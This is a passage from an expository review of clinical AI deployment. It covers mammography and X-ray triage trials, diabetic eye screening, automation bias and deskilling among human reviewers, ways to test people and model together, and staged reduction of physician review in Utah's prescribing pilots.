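Hospitals can tolerate an alert this inaccurate because ordinary care doesn't depend on it. Nurses still measure blood pressure and temperature, and doctors still examine patients who look ill. If a hospital cut back on these checks because it had the alert, the 58 patients in the Michigan example would lose their main protection. A clinician also needs to review each alert before treatment starts. At the accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured, a system that started antibiotics automatically would treat about three to seven patients without sepsis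 for each one who had it.

### One or two readers for a mammogram

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists would read it. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

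*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) presents the trial's final results. Nearly 106,000 women took part. Half had their mammograms read with AI support, and half had them read by two radiologists without AI. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment. Counting these cancers is a good test of screening because it also reveals cancers that every reader missed.

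There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it did not establish a reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, although the press account, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls the difference a 12% reduction. Sensitivity was clearly better with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

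The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not apply in other settings. Less experienced radiologists might miss more cancers when reading alone.

A software update can also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a programme that kept the rule "two readers for a score of 10" would apply it to different women. A change in the images can have a similar effect. Kelly, Wilson, Warren and their colleagues (2026) had to reset the threshold of another mammography system when they put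 it into live use, because its input differed too much from the earlier data.

The Spanish AITIC trial, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in March 2026, tested removing the one remaining radiologist from the reading of low-scoring mammograms. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the details. The software, the same version as in MASAI, labelled mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and in the AI arrangement nobody read them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. For comparison, two radiologists without AI read the images of all 31,301 women.

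| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads low-risk mammograms | One radiologist | Nobody |
| Reading work | 44% less | 64% less |
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | 15% more |
| False alarms | Specificity unchanged | Women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5% |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 with AI, 1.76 without, per 1,000 women | Not measured |

The software in AITIC cleared 19,917 women, of whom at least 11 had cancer. In routine use, nobody would have found those cancers until the women had symptoms or came back for screening two years later. Radiologists found them in the trial only because they had to read every exam for the comparison. They may have missed others, and because every woman went through both arrangements, interval cancers could not be used to compare the two arrangements.

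Nine of the 11 known misses were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. A programme could exclude these examinations from automatic clearance and have a radiologist read them, which would remove most of the known misses. It would not solve the problem of extra recalls, which occurred mainly with ordinary mammograms. Across the whole trial, the AI arrangement called back about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

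### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

In the next arrangement, software issues the report by itself when it judges an X-ray normal, and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. This could reduce radiologists' workload. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have waited more than 30 days for a report. Hospitals there cannot use the arrangement yet because British rules require a human to sign each report, although a product from the company Oxipit has European certification for it.

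The safe default is to send an X-ray to a radiologist unless the software rates it as very likely to be normal. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which a cautious threshold gave a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28% to 67%, so many normal X-rays still go to a radiologist. The table applies these figures to 1,000 X-rays, assuming a sensitivity of exactly 99%.

| Abnormal X-rays | Specificity | Reported as normal by software | Abnormal X-rays among them | Left for radiologists |
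|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 604 | 1 | 396 |
| 100 | 28% | 253 | 1 | 747 |
| 400 | 67% | 406 | 4 | 594 |
| 400 | 28% | 172 | 4 | 828 |

The first two rows could describe preventive check-ups, where *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* says 1% to 20% of images are abnormal. The other two could describe a hospital ward with many sick patients. If a hospital extended the software from check-ups to the ward, the share of wrong "normal" reports would rise from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 100 at the higher specificity, and the radiologists would save less work. That assumes the software is equally accurate on the ward, but it may well be less accurate, because patients who have just had surgery often have expected changes on their X-rays that are hard to tell apart from complications. Excluding these patients is therefore an important condition.

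Another condition is a clear definition of "normal". In one study that Nash and colleagues describe, a normal X-ray had to show no chronic changes, while X-rays with minor findings were classed as "unremarkable". If software reports both kinds as normal, it can clear many more images, but a doctor cannot tell from the report whether the patient has an old scar on the lung. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to set the boundary before hospitals start using the software, and manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

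Doctors must also treat the software's report as the answer to a narrow question. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the referral letter can recommend one, but software that analyses only the image cannot. The doctor who ordered the X-ray is then the last person likely to catch the problem. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, this doctor can ask for a radiologist's opinion. If doctors took "normal" to mean "no cancer" and stopped asking, they would lose the best chance of correcting an error for that patient.

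Automation also makes it harder to detect errors afterwards. Hospitals usually check radiologists' work by comparing reports, which is impossible when the software's report is the only one. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists review a random sample of the X-rays that software has cleared. They think waiting for staff to report mistakes would probably not be enough, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

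The radiologists' work also changes. In the first row of the table, abnormal X-rays make up a tenth of the total but a quarter of those left for radiologists. Nash and colleagues fear that people who rarely see normal images will become less confident about calling one normal, and that a day of difficult cases will tire them. Mixing some normal X-rays back into the list would help with these problems and with the audit, but it would use up some of the time saved.

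The evidence is more limited here than in breast screening. Nash and colleagues cite no trial that followed patients to count later diagnoses, as MASAI did.

### Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. In autonomous screening for this condition, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No specialist reads the images before the patient gets the result. This software acts alone whether or not it refers the patient, whereas the X-ray software acts alone only when it finds nothing wrong.

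The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in the 900-patient trial behind that decision. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but its operating conditions explain why so much autonomy was acceptable. Clinics used one camera model and trained their staff to use it. The developers fixed the threshold in advance, and the procedure included image quality checks. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* notes that the trial included no images from handheld cameras, so its accuracy figures do not cover them.

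In a more recent study, software failed to refuse poor images and gave answers about eyes that trained people could not assess. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a system on 686 eyes at a community health centre in India. Human graders found the images of 50 eyes too poor to judge. The software rejected only 4. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, a clouding of the lens that can blur the photograph, and the software accepted all 21. If it had refused these images and the clinic had referred the patients, a specialist could have found the cataracts and examined the retina properly.

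Among the eyes that the graders could judge, the software identified about 86 of the 109 that needed a referral, a sensitivity of 78.9%. It found only 9 of 34 cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that threatens sight.

One response is to narrow what the AI screens for. The 2026 Italian study *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* excluded macular oedema because ordinary colour photographs do not show it reliably. It counted patients as needing referral only if they had moderate or worse retinopathy. This makes the accuracy figure less misleading, but it protects patients only if someone examines the macula in another way. A patient who hears "no referral needed" may reasonably conclude that both eyes are healthy and skip that examination.

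Clinics can do a lot to improve image quality. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, list missing and poor images among the main difficulties of screening in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* describes two programmes that reduced the number of unusable images, a national one by giving immediate feedback to the person taking the photograph and a hospital one by using drops to widen the pupil.

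Referring patients to a specialist is a safe default only if they attend. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a randomised trial in Rwanda in which staff told some patients immediately that the software had found a reason for referral, while others waited until a person had graded their images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, so nearly half did not attend even when they heard immediately.

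Retinopathy usually develops over years, and patients with diabetes should have their eyes examined regularly, so a later exam can catch a case that screening missed. Missing an early case may do no lasting harm if the patient returns a year later. But if the clinic has no way to call patients back, or the disease is already advanced, a patient whose case is missed can lose their sight.

### Separate cases or a clinician on every case

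Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, favour giving AI and clinicians separate cases or steps rather than having both work on the same decision. This fits the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that people working with AI do worse, on average, than whichever of the two performs better alone. Other researchers want a clinician on every case. Gommers said the MASAI mammography trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

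The two positions conflict only when AI and clinicians handle separate cases. If they handle separate *steps*, a clinician can still see every patient. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a British study, GEMINI, that worked this way. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's result, and a third decided if they disagreed. If the human decision was not to call a woman back but the software had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers looked again at the areas it had marked. The software could therefore prompt an extra review but never replace a human reading. This arrangement is very cautious, but it adds reading time when many programmes are short of radiologists.

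Dividing *cases* between AI and radiologists is an older idea in breast screening. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a system from the company Vara that referred a mammogram to a radiologist when its confidence was too low to rule out cancer. Its developers tested it on about 1.2 million past examinations. AITIC is much better evidence because it applied a similar division to women as they came for screening.

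AITIC appears to strongly support giving AI and clinicians separate cases, since the AI arrangement found more cancers with about a third of the reading. It missed 24 of the 252 known cancers. Of these, 13 were in mammograms that two radiologists had read with AI support, but that group contained almost all the cancers, and the radiologists found 228 of the 241. The other 11 were in mammograms that the software cleared automatically, where any cancer would be missed because no radiologist read them.

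Whether a radiologist should read the cleared mammograms depends partly on how much time this would take. Having one radiologist read each of the 19,917 would have found at most the 11 known cancers, or about one per 1,800 mammograms. At a minute per mammogram, that is 30 hours of work for each cancer. A programme with enough radiologists might well spend this time, while one with a long queue of women waiting for further tests might save more lives by assigning the radiologists to those tests.

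MASAI is stronger evidence for having a clinician review every case, because it was randomised and counted interval cancers. However, it compared one reader and AI with two readers, and a radiologist read every mammogram. It therefore shows that the second radiologist is often unnecessary, but not how much the first adds when the score is low. Both trials also mixed the two approaches. The software sorted the mammograms and then added marks to guide the radiologists on the ones they read, so the extra cancers found through sorting can't be separated from those found through the marks. A strict test of separate roles would have radiologists read the high-risk mammograms without the marks.

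For sepsis, the evidence is firmly against letting software handle whole cases alone, because it misses too many patients and most of its alerts are false. Giving it only certain steps looks more promising. At the 11 American hospitals, software continuously monitored patient records and a specialist team examined the patients it flagged. This is close to the approach Rajpurkar and Topol describe, and a clinician still sees every patient whose treatment might change.

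Eye screening offers the best case for leaving the clinician out, because waiting for a clinician to grade the images does harm. Suppose 100 patients need a referral. If software finds 79 of them, as in the Indian study, and 51.5% of those attend, as in Rwanda, about 41 reach a specialist. If a person finds all 100 but gives the results later, and 39.6% attend, about 40 do. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different countries and software, but it shows how a less accurate result can help as many patients if it comes while they are still in the clinic. The comparison would change if a specialist could read the images within minutes over the internet.

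Public opinion may limit automation even where the results are good. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously. Involving a clinician in every case may reassure these people, but it protects them only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Experiments on deference to AI give some reason to doubt that clinicians will.

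In breast screening, a trial could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning the mammograms of women with low scores to one reader or none, then counting interval cancers. The trial would have to be very large, because MASAI needed nearly 106,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and these should be even rarer among women with low scores. Without such a trial, a programme that leaves these mammograms unread will not know how many cancers go undetected until the next appointment.

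## Testing whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Even when a procedure requires a qualified specialist to approve every case, the specialist may approve almost everything the model proposes. Reviewers can defer to the model, overlook its errors because they are rare, run short of time or lose the skill to check it. They can also reject correct output. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in patient care, often in simulations with written cases or old images, and very little in drug safety.

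### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides one of the clearest measurements of it in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

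| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating in fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic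 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, but only three had wrong recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

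Neither experiment shows how the participants would have done without AI, so part of each gap may come from correct advice helping them rather than wrong advice misleading them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, separates the two effects. Participants first interpreted images alone, then saw the software's heatmap and its yes-or-no answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

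Given these averages, the feedback would improve overall accuracy if the software was right in more than about a quarter of cases, or 43% for students. A department's overall results could therefore improve while its reviewers became worse at correcting the model.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. People also defer more when an output is hard to verify. In drug safety, this would make a proposed causality rating riskier than a proposed code, which a reviewer can compare with the reporter's own words.

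Evidence from routine care is scarcer and more reassuring. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received material that a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. The researchers trained a program to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They concluded that the specialists had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. But notes can look alike on average even if a few doctors accept a serious error, and the trial did not test for this by planting errors.

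### Missing errors because they are rare

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

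Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of mammograms instead of the usual 0.3%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, in one session.

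The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the later session. In the later session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. Besides the difference in how common cancer was, the radiologists knew in the later session that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, because no patient depended on the answer.

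When a model improves, its errors become rarer and its reviewer may miss a larger share of them. Suppose the laboratory miss rates applied to a reviewer who checks every case and introduces no errors. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer misses 16% of its errors, so 1.6% of all cases end up wrong. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, the reviewer misses 30% of its errors, so 0.3% of all cases end up wrong. Patients are much safer with the new version, but the model's errors have fallen tenfold while the final errors have fallen only about fivefold. A risk assessment that assumed the reviewer still missed 16% of errors would predict a final error rate of 0.16%, about half the 0.3% in this example.

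The same problem may affect specialists who check the reports that the seriousness classifier leaves unflagged. In the earlier example, 500 of the 81,500 unflagged reports (0.6%) were serious, making them about as rare as cancer on the mammograms that Evans and colleagues studied. The assumption that specialists would recognise 98% of the serious ones is probably too optimistic. However, the experiments tested people searching images, and people reading reports may behave differently.

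### Running short of time

Time pressure is a plausible cause of poor review, but there is little direct evidence of how much it matters. The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath, a clinical trials website, lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias. But all participants had the same 75 minutes, so the trial could not measure the effect of time pressure.

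Time limits what a reviewer can check. At six minutes per report, a specialist can read 70 reports in seven hours. If 140 arrive, the specialist has three minutes for each, which may be enough to read the model's label and a short account but not the attached hospital records. The specialist then has little choice but to trust the model on anything that only the records could reveal. A test that allows six minutes per report would therefore be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors on the department's busiest days.

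### Losing the skill to check

Even a careful reviewer with enough time must be able to recognise the right answer without help. The best-known evidence that regular AI use can weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. They used it on some days and switched it off on others.

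*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

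The study compared two periods of routine care without randomisation. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients may explain part of the decline. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found.

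A Norwegian trial in routine care found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
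|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often after the AI period than before it and three found them more often, so the averages hide changes in opposite directions.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Differences between patients may also explain part of the Polish decline, or the Norwegian trial may have been too small to detect a modest loss. Some of its inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

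AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection had better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

If the loss is real but temporary, it would still matter to a department that relies on specialists whenever its model fails, because they would have to take over when they were least used to working alone. It would also distort comparisons between people working with and without AI, because regular users may do worse than usual when researchers take it away. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in some colonoscopy trials, but Zhou thinks the idea is hard to support without examining how each trial was designed. A department can avoid this distortion by measuring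 its reviewers' unaided performance before it introduces the model.

### Rejecting correct output

Reviewers can also do harm by trusting a model too little. CIOMS warns drug safety staff about confirmation bias and advises them to consider that an unexpected output may be right.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with the model therefore gained almost nothing from its better answers. They may have rejected good advice or not known how to ask for it.

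*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with the doctor. The model compared its reasoning with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. The 70 doctors scored 82% when they gave an opinion first and 85% when the model did, compared with 75% without AI. The model alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either result with AI. This time the doctors gained most of the model's advantage, but they did not improve on the model. This is roughly what Vaccaro and colleagues' wider analysis would predict.

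The trial also shows why average scores are not enough, since they can hide cases in which doctors would have done better to keep their original answer. When the model gave the second opinion, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 of 146 cases and worsened in 12.

People may also reject or ignore output because the system annoys them. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues note that false markings can be exhausting. They suggest that aversion to the software may be one reason experienced doctors gained nothing from it.

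Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could help them catch more of the model's errors but also lead them to reject more of its correct answers, so a test has to measure both.

### A test of people and model together

CIOMS says there is little experience of testing people and AI as a team in drug safety. The following procedure combines its advice with methods from the clinical experiments.

1. Choose several reviewers with the same qualifications as the people who will do the work, because skills and preferences vary.
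2. Have experts who have not seen the model's output decide the right answer to each case, using written rules.
3. Take cases from the intended population, and keep serious cases about as rare as they are in practice.
4. Plant errors of both kinds, missed cases and false alarms. Model them on errors that the system made in earlier tests, so that they are neither absurd nor unusually subtle.
5. Use the real screen and the real time limits. Even a change in the message that presents the software's recommendation can affect how many cancers people find, according to *The message matters*.
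6. Have reviewers also judge the cases without the model. If the same people do both, vary the order and leave a gap so that they forget the cases. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, left at least four weeks between readings when nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans with and without AI.
7. Score the model alone on the same cases.
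8. Count separately the errors that reviewers caught, accepted and introduced.

The department also needs a rule for disagreements between the reviewer and the model, as Wu and colleagues point out. If a second specialist will settle them in practice, the test should include that specialist.

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test cases, and the reviewers' final answers are as follows.

| Model's output | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
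|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 100 cases | 62 errors caught | 38 errors accepted |
| Right in 900 cases | 873 correct outputs kept | 27 errors introduced |

Together, the reviewers and the model made 65 errors, compared with 100 for the model alone. The reviewers accepted more than a third of the model's errors, which their combined accuracy of 93.5% does not show.

The reviewers' results without the model help to explain why. If they also got 15 of the 38 accepted cases wrong when they worked alone, those 15 were probably difficult, and the model may have misled them on the other 23. If they made only 60 errors in the 1,000 cases alone, adding the model has made the results slightly worse, even though they correct most of its mistakes. For a seriousness classifier, the department should draw up this table separately for serious and non-serious reports, because a missed serious report usually matters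 more than a false alarm.

Testing reviewers on enough errors takes a long time if the errors are kept realistically rare. To be 95% confident that reviewers overlook fewer than 5% of the serious reports the model missed, a department would need them to find every one of about 60 such reports. If 0.6% of unflagged reports are serious, a test set with that many serious reports would contain nearly 10,000 reports and take almost 1,000 hours to read.

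A set in which half of the reports were serious would take only 12 hours, but reviewers would probably do better on it than in daily work, as the radiologists did. CIOMS also warns that adding true cases to a test set makes a larger share of the model's flags correct than in real use. It adds that if staff find the extra cases with a search shortcut, the set may lack the cases that are hardest for the model, which makes the model's sensitivity look too high.

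The method that Evans and colleagues used could solve this problem. A department whose specialists read all unflagged reports could add 60 serious test reports to the 81,500 that arrive over a year. This would raise the share of serious reports from 0.61% to 0.69%, a change reviewers are unlikely to notice. Sixty test reports would be enough to assess the team, but six reviewers would each see only about 10, too few to judge individuals.

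The department would have to prevent test reports from entering its safety database or reaching a regulator. In the mammography study, the researchers gave the test cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official results. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report.

The right answers are harder to establish for some drug safety tasks. CIOMS notes that researchers cannot hide past safety signals from experts who already know about them. A reviewer who "detects" a famous side effect in old data may just remember it. Unaided experts' judgements are also a poor standard if the team is supposed to do better than they do. One solution is to record the team's decisions on new combinations of medicine and event, then score them when better evidence is available. This could take years, and few of the combinations would turn out to be real harms.

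### Evidence for the remedies

There is limited experimental support for asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first scored 82% overall, and those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. The trial was too small to establish a difference of that size. However, the doctors who saw the answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

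This result leaves open whether judging first protects against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the model was better than the doctors on average, so following it usually helped. But participants in the radiography study judged first, and their accuracy still fell when the software was wrong. The strongest reason to record a first judgement may be that it shows which answers the model changed. The department should hide that judgement from a language model until the model has answered, since the model may otherwise repeat it.

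One randomised trial directly supports the use of confidence cues. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

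The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. The ratings were an average from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's own estimate of its confidence, so the result supports an independent check more than showing a model's own uncertainty score. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted but share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, so a department should test the cue on the model's natural errors before relying on it.

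Planted test cases can improve vigilance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only a tenth of the displays contained one. When the researchers added known targets and feedback, students found more of the real targets and raised no more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback was not the main cause. The added targets helped mainly with real targets that looked similar to them.

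This remedy is difficult to apply to drug safety. The extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to as much as 25%, but 60 test reports a year would hardly change how common serious reports seem. Test cases rare enough to measure normal performance are therefore probably too rare to improve it. A department also cannot plant examples of a reaction nobody has imagined, so the remedy may do little for the most worrying kind of missed signal. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that short bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms in earlier experiments.

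The evidence that explanations help reviewers catch errors is much weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written reasons for an output do not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. In the radiography study, a heatmap showed participants where the software had detected a problem, but wrong output still misled some of them. An explanation may be more useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the sentence that mentions a hospital stay, but this design would need to be tested.

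Training alone is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch the model's errors. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when given wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

None of these studies tested a limit on reviewers' workload. In laboratory searches for rare targets, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and having two people search gave mixed results. A limit is still sensible if reviewers have no time to read the evidence they need to check, but a department should not assume that the extra time will make them disagree with the model when it is wrong.

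There is also no good evidence that regular work without AI preserves skill, though it seems a natural way to do so. The Polish doctors already worked without the software on some days, and on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced.

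## Setting operating conditions and reducing review in stages

A context-of-use statement describes the cases a model may handle, but a model often produces answers for other cases too, as the eye-screening software in India did for unusable images. Each limit therefore needs a check that runs separately from the model, and a person to receive the cases that fail the check. The unreviewed seriousness classifier could have the following checks.

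| Condition | How the company enforces it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A simple program checks the language, attachments and required fields before the model runs | A specialist rates the report |
| Population | The program looks up the medicine on a dated list | A specialist rates the report |
| Threshold | Only two named managers can change the setting, and the software records each change | The old setting stays |
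| Hand-over | A patient's age under 18, or any mention of death or pregnancy, stops the automatic label | A specialist rates the report |
| Response time | A clock starts when a report reaches the specialist's list | A deputy receives it after one working day |
| Fallback | The program tests every hour whether the model is responding | Specialists rate all new reports |
| Stopping | Any specialist can pause the system | Only the head of drug safety can restart it |

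Pausing should be easier than restarting because an unnecessary pause adds some hours of reading, while delaying a pause can let errors accumulate. Response times depend on the decision. One working day is reasonable for side-effect reports on an old medicine, but a sepsis alert may need an answer within minutes.

The log should record the input, the model's version and score, the threshold, who reviewed the case and what they changed. Without the version and threshold, the company can't work out later which reports a faulty setting affected.

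Limits can also restrict what a model may do with the cases it accepts. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI agent that helps patients with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, but only within predetermined clinical limits, according to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). If separate software enforces such limits, a fault in the model can still lead to a poor dose, but not to one outside the permitted range.

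### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily waive some state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Since January 2026, a Doctronic system has handled prescription renewals. In October, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which AI chooses a patient's first prescription for acne. Both plans reduce physician review in three stages. The renewal terms below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Most of the acne terms come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

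| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with a verified identity and an existing prescription | Adults without severe acne |
| What the AI may issue | 30, 60 or 90 days of a listed medicine, with no change to the treatment | A treatment for the skin from preapproved options |
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
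| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |
| Hand-over to a clinician | Conflicting information, a complex case or a safety concern, or at the request of the patient or pharmacist | Poor results at a weekly check-in, or a need for other kinds of medicine |

Sources differ on the size of the stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) puts the limit of the second stage at the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described that stage as "approximately 500" further patients in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. For renewals, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be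 a much larger test than the 250 patients in the contract.

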